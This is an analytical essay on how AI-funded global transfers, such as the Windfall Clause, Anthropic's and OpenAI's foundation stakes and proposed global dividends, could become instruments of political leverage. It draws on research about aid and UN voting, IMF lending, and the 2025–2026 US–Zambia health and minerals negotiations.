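# Preventing AI-funded global transfers from becoming instruments of political leverage

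## The proposed transfers and where leverage could enter

An AI-funded transfer is money or a service provided to people or governments in another country and paid for from AI profits, AI company shares or taxes on AI. The case for such transfers starts with where AI income goes. A few firms, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and much of the income may stay where those firms are. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth, cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would reach the Global South outside China. She argues that the countries most exposed to job losses often have the smallest tax base to cushion them.

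Rich countries have sent money to poorer ones for decades, and they have often wanted something in return. Political leverage means using the promise, delay or withdrawal of a transfer to change what a recipient does on an unrelated matter, as when a government withholds a payment until the recipient changes its vote at the United Nations. Capture is a separate problem, in which a state or company steers a fund's decisions towards its own interests and away from the fund's stated purpose. A company that gets a fund to buy the company's products has captured a decision, even if nobody asks the recipient for anything.

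### Who would pay, and for what

The best-known early plan is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed in 2020. An AI company would sign a contract now, promising to give away a share of its profits if they ever passed a set percentage of world output. Yelizarova gives 1 percent as an example. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion in profit in a single year, which no company has done. A threshold this high makes the promise easy to sign but also easy to escape, since, as Yelizarova points out, companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below it indefinitely.

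She lists other sources of funding. A public body could hold shares in AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers. Shares carry a legal claim on future value and are harder to evade than a pledge about profits, but the body has to acquire them early and guess correctly where the value will end up. AI developers could require large companies that automate away much of their workforce to pay into a global fund as a condition of continued access, which works only as long as the developers act together. Governments could also tax AI-driven gains and send part of the proceeds abroad. The choice of source determines who can stop the money, such as the company's management for a profit pledge or a legislature for a tax.

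Yelizarova would spend the money on a global dividend, a recurring payment to individuals from something like a sovereign wealth fund that belonged to no single country. Payments would begin with the poorest communities and widen as the fund grew. Her two precedents give recipients different legal protection. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but residents own no part of the fund and the state can cut or pause the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. A person whose payment an official can lawfully pause has a reason to keep that official happy. Adults in both places can at least vote on who holds office. Recipients of a global dividend would have no such vote unless the fund's designers created one.

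Cash is only one thing a transfer can consist of. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a longer GovAI report, distinguish three:

- **Resources** for building AI: computing power, datasets, technical training. Several countries might share a pool of computers, much as they share equipment for particle physics at the European laboratory CERN.
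- **Access** to finished systems, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries or export loans from the government of a country that makes them.
- **Financial proceeds**, through company pledges, larger aid budgets, a multilateral fund, or an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

Clare and colleagues judge that financial proceeds give recipients the most flexibility but face significant practical hurdles. They warn that some arrangements could create dependencies that leading AI states could use to influence the countries relying on them. That danger seems greatest with access to AI, because a supplier can switch off a model at any time, whereas nobody can take back cash that has been spent. A health ministry that had rebuilt its clinics around subsidised software would then lose far more than the value of the subsidy.

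Many plans would keep the money at home. The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI has proposed and the national fund in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pay only Americans. The scheme that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out in a 2021 essay would do the same. As Yelizarova describes it, large corporations would give equity to a public fund, which could make yearly payments to all US citizens. None of these plans is an AI-funded transfer, because no money crosses a border. But they draw on the same pool of profits and shares, and they shape the domestic debate, because a politician who wants to send part of that pool abroad has to tell voters why. The politician may be tempted to answer that the money buys the country friends, which is an argument for using transfers as leverage.

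### The pledges of 2026

AI-funded global transfers were mostly theoretical until the autumn of 2026. On 18 October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), left the uses open, though the company might explore "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in its value above a baseline. None of the fund's shares may go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it.

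Some terms have come out since, mostly because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company put 846.8 million shares into the fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the close on 23 November. The baseline is reportedly the initial price of $83 a share, which would put the first possible addition near $124.50. Anthropic has said it will disclose more about governance in the coming months, but it has given no timetable for payouts.

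In the meantime, the company controls the fund because it wholly owns it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, describes who governs the company. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the firm, elects a majority of the directors. An entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. This structure gives no formal voice to governments or households that might one day depend on the fund.

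Larger sums have been pledged outside the fund, on weaker terms. The co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the initial share price. Canelakes reported that the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their timing and recipients are undecided. Employees have pledged roughly $23 billion in shares by one estimate, and company matching would add about $53 billion at $95 a share. Most of those shares will stay locked up until the spring of 2027.

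The OpenAI Foundation is older and, on paper, bigger. It is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, with a 26 percent stake and the power to appoint the company's board (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, roughly 0.025 percent of its holdings. Its grantmaking has since picked up. In December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million.

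Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by pledging one share in SpaceX to "every kid in America" in 2027. Chapman (2026), in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, estimated the total value at $10.66 billion, based on about 73 million children and a share price of $146.03. Musk gave no details of how the plan would work, and it covers only children in the US.

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both state purposes broad enough to cover people abroad, so either could become a large source of AI-funded transfers. If Anthropic's fund paid out 5 percent of $74 billion each year, it would have $3.7 billion to give. Split among a billion people, that is less than $4 each, which is hardly worth the cost of sending, but ten million people would get $370 each, which could matter a great deal to a poor household. A fund of this size therefore has to choose its recipients, and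 anyone seeking political leverage would want control over that choice.

### Leverage and ordinary conditions

Almost every transfer comes with conditions, and most are unobjectionable. A fund that pays for school meals will want to see receipts, count the meals and stop paying if the money is stolen. These demands serve the transfer's own purpose. A rough test is whether a contributor (a government, company or foundation that puts money in) would still want the condition if it had no other interests in the recipient country. Such a contributor would still want an audit, but it would have no use for a mining licence, a naval base or a vote at the United Nations.

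In some cases, the test classifies a sensible demand as leverage. Among the geopolitical motives for benefit sharing, Clare and colleagues list making access conditional on a country's adopting common rules for AI safety. If the benefit is a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, rules about securing the model concern the thing being shared. The same demand attached to cash for farmers is leverage, even if the safety rules are sensible. A proper condition can also become leverage if a fund applies it unevenly. Requiring an audit of every recipient protects the money, but suddenly requiring one of a single government, a week after it opposed a major contributor, punishes that government.

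How easily a contributor can do this depends on the route the money takes. Bilateral aid goes directly from one government to another country, so the government that wants the favour also controls the payment. An AI company that struck its own deal with a foreign ministry would be in much the same position. A multilateral fund pools money from several contributors and distributes it under shared rules, so a contributor who wants to attach a demand has to get the others to accept it or find a way to bypass them. One way is earmarking, where the contributor gives to the multilateral body but dictates the country or purpose. If a contributor gives $100 million that the fund may spend only in one allied state, the money passes through shared accounts, but the contributor has still chosen who gets it.

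Votes at the United Nations are often cited as what a contributor wants, partly because they are on public record and researchers can compare them from year to year. The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, whatever its size or wealth. Important questions, such as peace and security, need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. Most General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

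### One dollar, six points of entry

Suppose an AI company in California earns a dollar and promises it to poor households abroad, including a farming family in Malawi. Someone could attach a demand to the money at six points between the company and the family.

Leverage could first enter at the **source**, where the money begins as profit, company shares or tax revenue. Anyone who can still withhold it can attach conditions. A legislature might do this when it sets the budget. A company's executives could signal that next year's contribution depends on how African governments regulate its products. The company's home government could also pressure the company before any money leaves the country.

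Next, somebody has to decide whether the dollar goes to Malawi or Zambia. Without a fixed **allocation rule**, officials decide case by case, and each case is a chance to bargain. A published allocation formula, which calculates each recipient's share from data such as population and income, leaves them less room to bargain. It also moves the dispute to an earlier stage, when people choose which data to count and how heavily.

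People still have to administer the formula. The fund's board approves the budget, hires the director, interprets the rule when data are missing or disputed, and decides whether a coup or a corruption scandal justifies suspending a country. A board member with a veto could hold up Malawi's payment over a trade quarrel that has nothing to do with the recipients, and could do so without mentioning the quarrel, by requesting further study.

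Some of the dollar is spent on **purchasing** before the family receives any. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends unconditional cash to poor households, pays by mobile phone, and Pollard reported that it offers phones for about $15 to people who lack one, usually deducting the cost from the first payment. It has spent part of this year securing investment for a supply chain that could provide many more. At the scale of a national programme, contracts for phones, identity checks and software become valuable enough to compete for. Tied aid reserves such contracts in advance, because the recipient must spend it on goods or services from the contributor's own country or company. An AI company that made its contribution in credits for its own computing service would be both contributor and seller.

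The rest of the dollar then has to pass through a **payment system** of banks in two countries, a currency exchange and a mobile-money firm, any of which can refuse it. The contributor's government can forbid its banks to deal with the recipient country. The recipient's government can also interfere, since it licenses the mobile-money firm and may control the identity register. Local officials who enrolled only their party's supporters would be using a foreign transfer as leverage over their own citizens, and a fund that monitored only its contributors would miss this.

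The last point where leverage could enter is **renewal**, when the family has received one dollar and the fund needs money for the next. Many multilateral funds raise money through a replenishment, a periodic round in which contributors pledge new sums, and each round gives every contributor a new chance to ask for something in return. An endowment removes much of that opportunity, because the fund owns the assets permanently and pays for its spending from the returns. Leverage is also hardest to observe at renewal. If Malawi's government knows that a large contributor will decide in March whether to renew its funding, it may vote in February to avoid displeasing that contributor, even if nobody has asked it to.

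Direct ownership could remove some of the intermediaries. Musk wrote in reply to Anthropic, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," and a person who truly owned a share would not depend on a board or a renewal. Yelizarova describes how a similar idea went wrong in Russia after the Soviet collapse. The state gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people were short of cash and unfamiliar with markets, and they sold cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to a public education campaign and a steadier economy. Direct ownership takes power away from the people who would have run the fund, but some of that power may pass to those with the cash to buy the shares.

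### Rivalry and self-interest

Governments may care about these six points for reasons larger than any one payment. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing to become part of the soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, as foreign aid has. They think it could affect the world order more than aid has, because middle-sized powers have less to offer in AI than in aid. A country that dislikes one aid donor's terms can often find another donor, but it has few alternatives to American and Chinese AI. They also take little reassurance from earlier promises to share. Poorer countries have given researchers access to genetic material under international agreements but have usually not received the resulting pandemic products, and most have been left behind in space exploration despite the United Nations' call for it to benefit all humankind.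 Wiaterek and Snoeij want recipients to have bargaining power. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and might use that position to demand better terms.

Others think the same rivalry is the only motive strong enough to get anything shared. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that states may be reluctant to divert resources or hand over strategically important models, and some people now associated with the Trump administration have argued for spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. On this view, states will contribute only if they get something in return, so a fund that gave them no leverage would have no contributors. Wiaterek and Snoeij accept that an appeal to American interests "may move the needle in the near term", but object that it would later concentrate still more power in two capitals and give everyone else little more autonomy.

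The self-interest argument is strongest for chips and models, which governments already restrict through export controls. It is weaker for shares that companies have set aside, because no legislature has to vote for those, although the companies remain subject to American law and to pressure from Washington. The argument also fails to separate a state's selfish reasons for wanting a fund to exist from its control over particular payments. Clare and colleagues mention one selfish reason that requires no such control, which is that countries may race less recklessly to develop AI if they expect a share of the gains whoever wins. A contributor with that motive gets the benefit it wanted even if Malawi votes against it at the United Nations every time. Bilateral aid provides the longest record of government behaviour for judging whether enough contributors would settle for so diffuse a return.

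## What bilateral aid shows about buying political support

Governments that give bilateral aid have often wanted something more definite in return. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, Alesina and Dollar (2000) found that a poor country's poverty and sound economic policy helped predict how much aid it got, but so did being a donor's former colony or political ally. They concluded that political and strategic considerations counted for as much as need and policy. In their 1998 working paper, they had written that politics counted "much more than" need, but they softened the phrase before publication, so the claim that donors ignore poverty is closer to the draft than to the published paper. They also found that countries received more aid when they became more democratic, and that donors differed considerably from one another.

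Researchers usually measure political alliance by voting alignment, or how often two countries vote the same way in the UN General Assembly. The measure is convenient but ambiguous. France and a former colony may vote alike, and France may send it aid, because of their long shared history, without either government having bargained over anything. The estimated link between alignment and aid also depends on how researchers calculate alignment, while the estimated effect of colonial history is more robust. To tell whether a donor is buying support or helping an existing friend, researchers need an event that suddenly makes a country more useful to the donor but changes nothing else about it.

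### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

Election to the UN Security Council gives a country more political influence with little immediate change in its need for aid. From 1 January, a new member holds one of fifteen votes on sanctions and war for two years, and it cannot stand for immediate re-election. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this rotation to test whether American aid rises when a country joins the council and falls when it leaves.

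An elected member's vote on the Council may be worth buying because the permanent members cannot reach the required nine votes on their own. Its share of voting power alone would hardly justify the expense. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by O'Neill that each permanent member has 19.6 percent of the voting power and each elected member less than 0.2 percent, since only permanent members have a veto.

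Countries do not win seats on the UN Security Council at random. Regional groups nominate candidates, the General Assembly must approve them by a two-thirds majority, and some governments run expensive campaigns. Brazil sat on the Council in 16 of the years from 1946 to 2001, and Paraguay in two. Countries that often win seats probably differ from the rest in ways that also affect their aid, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is misleading. In Kuziemko and Werker's data, that comparison shows members receiving about 4.6 times as much American aid. To avoid this problem, Kuziemko and Werker compared each country's aid during its years on the Council with its aid in other years.

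Their records covered American economic and military aid, loans as well as grants, to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. That gave them 5,425 observations, each of one country in one year. Leaving out some controls, they estimated:

ln(aid) = country effect + year effect + regional trend + *b* × member

Here "member" equals 1 in a year when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for whatever keeps a country's aid permanently high or low, and the year effect accounts for changes in the total American aid budget. The coefficient *b* is the change in the logarithm of aid associated with a seat. Kuziemko and Werker estimated it at 0.466, which means a seat raised American aid to e^0.466, or about 1.59, times its usual level. That 59 percent increase was worth about $16 million a year to a typical developing country.

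Such a rise could have innocent explanations. A seat gives a poor government a platform to describe its needs, and donors might simply respond. Or a country might be opening up to the world, which would help it both win a seat and attract aid. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations in two ways.

They first asked whether the bonus grew when votes mattered more. They divided the years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received almost no extra aid in the years with the least coverage. In the years with the most, which included the start of the Korean War and the Gulf War of 1991, they received nearly 170 percent more aid than usual, an increase of about $45 million. Governments begin campaigning for a seat years in advance and cannot foresee what crises will occur during their term. Cameroon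 and Angola, for example, could not have known that they would be members when the Bush administration wanted support for invading Iraq in 2003.

They then followed aid through each stage of membership. Converted from logarithms to percentages, their estimates are:

| Stage | American aid compared with the usual level | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | No |
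| Year of election | +52% | At the 10 percent level |
| First year on the Council | +55% | No |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | At the 1 percent level |
| First year after leaving | +22% | No |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | No |

Vote buying is the most natural explanation for the timing of the aid. Aid did not start to rise before the election, as it should have if the country had been gaining influence more generally. It also did not stay high after the term, even though the country's needs were still there, which is hard to explain if donors had merely noticed those needs.

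There is good evidence that a seat raised American aid when the Council had something important to decide, but much weaker evidence of how much. The 59 percent estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers prefer. Its size also depends on how one treats years in which a country got no recorded American aid, because going from no aid to some aid is a very large change in logarithms. When Kuziemko and Werker dropped those years, the bonus in the busiest years fell to about 40 percent, which was still statistically significant. But members in the quietest years now appeared to get about 41 percent less than usual, which is hard to explain as vote buying.

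Judging a fund by its average behaviour can miss political interference. A contributor could leave the fund's allocations alone for years and intervene only before the one vote it cared about, and a twenty-year average would show almost no sign of the interference.

Kuziemko and Werker had data on which countries sat on the Council, but they did not test how members voted. Voting records from 1946 to 2015 help fill this gap. Allies of the United States received more bilateral aid when they voted with it on the Council, while members that voted against it did not. Countries politically further from the United States were rewarded through loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The United States has also sometimes punished a vote directly, as when it cut aid to Yemen for refusing to support the use of force against Iraq before the Gulf War.

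### Whether the money changes votes

The United States might be paying countries that would have voted with it anyway. The money would then buy no votes, but the poor would still lose any aid diverted from them. Whether aid follows votes is therefore a separate question from whether aid changes them.

Kuziemko and Werker thought it very hard to tell whether aid changes how Security Council members vote. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the aid. Diplomats also gauge support before they put a resolution to a vote, so most resolutions pass unanimously and few fail. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote.

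The General Assembly offers many more votes to study, though each matters less. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, examined 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They suspected that earlier researchers had disagreed about whether aid changed votes because they had lumped different kinds of aid together. General budget support is paid straight into a government's budget, and the government can spend it on almost anything. It has less freedom with tied aid or a loan for a power station. If a donor is buying votes, it should get more of them with the kinds of aid that governments value most.

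Causation can run both ways, since a country may get more aid because it votes with the United States. Dreher and colleagues therefore needed changes in American aid that had nothing to do with votes. They used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which, according to earlier research, does not depend on how recipients vote. If a famine leads these four countries to give more to Malawi, and the United States gives more at the same time, that part of the American increase presumably reflects the famine. If Malawi then votes with the United States more often, the aid has probably changed its votes.

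By this method, American programme aid (money not attached to a particular project) increased voting agreement with the United States, while project aid had no clear effect. Budget support accounted for most of the result. Untied grants also increased agreement, but loans did not. Budget support and untied grants had more than twice as much effect on votes that the State Department had classified as important as on votes in general.

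Dreher and colleagues called this "strong evidence", which seems too confident. The method works only if aid from the four donors predicts American aid, and they reported that it did not do so significantly after they controlled for other variables. When that first link is weak, the final estimates can be badly off. The Malawi example is fine in principle, but American aid may not follow Danish aid closely enough for the method to work. Even if it did, the American aid that rises and falls with Danish aid responds to need, so it is the part of the American budget least likely to contain bribes. Dreher and colleagues got similar results with a second method, based on past values of the same variables, but there they assumed that votes do not affect aid, which is the point in dispute.

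The evidence that donors give more aid to countries that vote with them is stronger than the evidence that aid changes how countries vote. American budget support has probably bought some votes in the General Assembly, but I would not rely on any estimate of how many.

In a study cited by Dreher and colleagues, Wang examined how 65 countries voted between 1984 and 1993 on matters the State Department considered important. Changes in American aid affected their votes, but the level of aid did not. A government that has received the same sum every year for a decade has little reason to trade votes for it, unlike one that expects a cut or hopes for an increase. If Wang is right, a large but predictable transfer may give the donor less leverage than a small one renegotiated every year.

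Dreher and colleagues found no comparable pattern for the other members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. Researchers disagree about whether those countries reward friendly votes with aid, but several have concluded that the Nordic countries do not. Some contributors, then, accept a diffuse return, so a fund's exposure to leverage depends partly on who contributes to it.

The results also complicate the case for cash, because the flexibility that recipients value also makes money for a government's budget a good way to buy its vote. Cash paid directly to households should be less useful for this purpose because ministers cannot spend it, though they may still want credit for it.

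Recipients seem to understand that aid is exchanged for political support. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, found that aid commitments to 93 developing countries were significantly related to how closely those countries voted with the United States and to the size and make-up of their General Assembly delegations. These associations do not establish whether friendly votes bring in aid or aid brings in the votes.

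China's aid is harder to study because its government publishes little about individual projects. AidData, a research group at William & Mary, compiles its own records of them. Researchers using those records have found that China's grants and cheapest loans in Africa went disproportionately to countries that voted with it at the United Nations, and that countries recognising Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, got much less. China's more commercial lending followed economic interests more closely. Unlike a vote, recognition continues until a government withdraws it, so a donor can enforce it for decades without making an explicit threat.

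### Whether political aid does less good

Buying political support with aid might not matter much if the money still built clinics. Vreeland and Dreher (2014), in *Consequences of Politically Motivated Aid*, describe the possibility that a donor gets a Council member's support and the member's government gets its payment without leaving the population worse off.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued that serving on the UN Security Council leaves a country's population worse off. They compared elected members with similar countries that had not served, and found that members had slower growth, less democracy and less press freedom in the years after their election. The differences were largest where the government was already undemocratic. They blamed aid, which lets an autocrat reward a small circle of supporters without pleasing anyone else. Bashir and Lim disputed that aid was the cause,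 and their objection has some force because a Council seat changes more about a country's position than its aid budget.

Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring asked a narrower question that avoids part of this dispute. They found that aid committed while a country was on the Council did less for growth than aid committed at other times. This implies that political aid does less good per dollar, not that it is harmful. One plausible reason is that a donor who needs a country's vote soon will not stop a payment over missing receipts. The donor may also approve a poor project because it can announce the project quickly.

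*Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War* observes that researchers generally treat strategy and development as alternative aims. That may be too simple for long alliances, since a government that needs an ally to hold out against a hostile neighbour has good reason to want the ally's economy to grow, while one that wants a single vote on a resolution does not. Kuziemko and Werker drew the fairly hopeful conclusion that, if donors gave much of their past aid for strategic purposes, its disappointing effect on poverty is weak evidence against aid given according to need.

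### The American health agreements

The United States has recently been using bilateral aid more openly as a bargaining tool. This began when President Trump suspended foreign assistance in January 2025. The State Department then halted most programmes worldwide, with early exceptions for security aid to Israel and Egypt and for emergency food, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift*. It is still unclear whether the cuts that followed tracked countries' UN votes.

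The aid cuts showed how much some countries depended on a single donor. The Center for Global Development projected that Somalia would lose aid equal to 6.1 percent of its 2023 national income, including 5.05 percentage points from American cuts. In Lesotho, American cuts accounted for nearly all of the lost aid.

The State Department then offered new money one country at a time. Its "America First Global Health Strategy" consists of bilateral agreements in which the United States promises health funding and the recipient promises to spend more of its own money on health. The department had signed 36 of them by 8 October 2026, according to its press release, published by allAfrica as *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026). They total more than $27.2 billion, including more than $16.1 billion from the United States.

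Zambia's negotiations were the most revealing. *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, funded 84 percent of the country's HIV work in 2024, and that 1.3 million Zambians take antiretroviral medicine. Zambia is one of the world's biggest copper producers and has large deposits of cobalt and lithium. In December 2025, the United States announced plans for a large grant package "in exchange for collaboration in the mining sector" and business reforms. In February, Zambia's government said that part of the proposed health deal did not serve the country's interests.

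The *New York Times* then obtained a State Department memo to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The memo argued that the United States would secure its priorities only by "demonstrating willingness to publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". PEPFAR's chief science officer, Mike Reid, resigned in protest.

In an earlier cut, announced in 2025, the United States said it would withdraw $50 million a year from Zambia's health sector over what it called "systemic theft" of donated medicines. Zimba (2026), in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*, reports that Zambia's government has since dismissed all 150 workers at the state agency that distributes medicines. Tying aid to stopping the theft was an ordinary condition, if a harsh one, because even a donor with no interest in copper would want the theft to stop. Such a donor would have no reason to threaten health funding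 over access to minerals.

Officials have denied any link. Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that he had never seen a draft health agreement that mentioned minerals, and that the real disagreements were about patient data and biological specimens. The State Department has also said that no agreement mentions critical minerals. These statements may well be true, but they do not rule out a link. Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, described one agreement on health and another on minerals, which his government had insisted on decoupling. Governments can link two agreements by refusing to sign one until the other is ready, even if neither text mentions the link.

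Outsiders have struggled to get access to the texts. According to Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*, the State Department posted its agreements with Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda on 13 March 2026 and took them down days later, after the *Times* report on Zambia. The agreements with Rwanda and Liberia became public only through leaks.

Zambia signed its health deal with the United States on 8 October, after a ten-month delay. The United States plans to provide $1.52 billion over five years, and Zambia has committed $975 million of its own. Zambia got the clauses on specimens and patient data removed, and the minerals talks now proceed separately. Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, judged that Zambia had won better terms than its neighbours. It is hard to know how much money, if any, Zambia gave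 up for these terms. Only days before the signing, Zambian officials had spoken of a $3.6 billion deal. The final total was $2.49 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

Other governments also resisted. Several African countries objected to providing patient data (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*). Zimbabwe and Ghana refused the terms they were offered, and neither was among the 36 signatories in October. Kenya was among them, although its High Court had suspended the data-sharing part of its agreement in December 2025 while considering a legal challenge.

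A country's right to refuse is harder to use when refusing could interrupt the treatment of a million people. Zambia could hold out partly because it had copper to bargain with, which was also why it came under pressure. A country with nothing its donor wants would escape the pressure, but it would have little to offer if the donor lost interest.

The United States has shifted some aid towards minerals without any public threat. In June 2026 Zambia and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, agreed to widen the use of a $491 million farming grant. Part of it will now pay for roads serving the Lobito Corridor, a route for carrying copper and cobalt to Angola's coast (*Zambia and US Expand $491 Million Grant to Power Critical Minerals Future*, 2026). Farmers can use the roads too, so they may not lose much. But the grant now serves an American interest it did not serve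 when the two governments signed it in 2024.

The minerals agreement remains unsettled. Africa Intelligence reported in *Foreign minister expected in Washington* (2026) that Haimbe was travelling to Washington in late November to advance it. Nearly all of the five years of health funding is still to come, and the American embassy says only that the United States "intends to provide" it. The two negotiations are separate for now, but Washington could link them whenever it chooses.

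## How powerful states influence multilateral funds

The usual remedy for this kind of linkage is to pool money from several donors. If the United States had paid for Zambia's HIV treatment through a multilateral fund, it would have needed other contributors to agree to withhold the money over copper. *Trading Favors?* (2020) notes that strategic interests are generally thought to influence lenders such as the World Bank less than they influence individual governments. This is partly true, but members of the UN Security Council seem to get better treatment from multilateral bodies too.

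### What Council members gain

Kuziemko and Werker found that a seat on the UN Security Council raised a country's American aid by 59 percent. They ran the same test on development aid from UN agencies, using 4,041 observations from 1960 to 2001. On average, a seat raised UN aid by 8 percent, or about $1 million a year for a typical developing country, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the years when the Council was most in the news, members got 53 percent more UN aid than usual, or about $8 million, a statistically significant increase. They argue that a smaller effect than for American aid makes sense because officials from many countries must cooperate to distribute UN aid, whereas the United States can send its own money without anyone else's support.

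When Kuziemko and Werker looked at the five largest agencies separately, only UNICEF, the UN children's fund, showed a clear effect, with a 63 percent rise in the busiest years. The United States has long had unusual influence there. Every executive director from 1947 until the time of the study was American. In 1995 Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, recommended ending or greatly reducing funds for every UN organisation except UNICEF. Kuziemko and Werker took the result as a sign that the United States was using UNICEF in its foreign policy.

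The UNICEF finding is weaker than it sounds. It was the only one of fifteen estimated effects (five agencies in three kinds of year) to pass the usual 5 percent test, which about one in twenty would pass by luck if there were no real effects. UNICEF also gave the average country only about $2 million a year, so a 63 percent increase comes to little more than $1 million, far short of the $8 million to be explained. Excluding the years in which a country got no UN aid reduces the overall estimate from 53 percent to about 14 percent. UN aid probably favoured Council members in tense years, but it is much less certain that UNICEF was the channel.

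The evidence on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is firmer. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, paying in instalments that it can stop if the borrower does not carry out agreed economic reforms. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, followed 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that a country was more likely to be in an IMF programme while it sat on the Council. They controlled for economic and political conditions, lasting differences between countries and changes from year to year. The relationship held when they re-estimated it with many different combinations of control variables, a procedure called extreme bounds analysis. They also found some evidence that Council members' programmes carried fewer conditions.

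Council members also get more World Bank projects, but the size of their loans does not seem to change. These lenders may therefore grant favours mostly through approvals and easy terms, which a fund could miss if it checked only how much money each country received.

Some individual cases look suspicious. Gabon became independent in 1960 but had neither a Council seat nor an IMF programme until 1978, when it got its first of each. Tanzania got its first of each in 1975. An IMF spokesman attributed the Tanzanian loan to the oil crisis, which is plausible, although Dreher and colleagues point out that the loan's conditions were notably weak. Zimbabwe was on the Council in 1992 and had just agreed an IMF loan when it failed to support a resolution against Iraq. According to the journalist John Pilger, the IMF threatened it with new conditions, and it went on to support eleven such resolutions.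 The case for a general pattern does not depend on his account.

### Influence without a vote

Formal votes are the most visible way to influence a multilateral lender. At the IMF, votes follow economic size, and when Dreher and colleagues wrote, the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) held nearly 40 percent of them. Even together, those five could not outvote all the other members, and they sometimes disagree with one another.

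Much of the influence seems to occur outside formal votes. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2025) describes two earlier findings about the World Bank. Loans to governments friendly with the United States reached the Bank's board faster than other loans. Payments on already approved loans tended to fall off before elections in which a government unfriendly to the United States was trying to stay in power. Neither practice required a board decision, so the board's minutes would show nothing unusual.

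Researchers mostly infer such influence from statistics, because the people involved seldom write it down. In Haiti's case, however, emails released through a lawsuit under the US Freedom of Information Act showed American officials working privately to cut off international lenders' loan payments to the country.

Powerful states often influence multilateral funds without intervening directly. Clark and Dolan studied the conditions on World Bank loans and found that countries voting with the United States at the UN had to make fewer reforms. They think this is because the Bank's staff, knowingly or not, design programmes that the United States will like. An economist who expects the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, to object to a tough programme for one of its allies may write a milder one to avoid an argument. Clark and Dolan did not find that the countries that voted with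 the United States had traded favours for active American intervention.

A rule against instructing staff would do little to stop them from anticipating what a powerful shareholder wants, because they act without being told. It might help to give staff less discretion, or to give the shareholder less say over their careers and budgets. Some anticipation is harmless, such as when staff collect receipts because they expect a contributor to ask for them.

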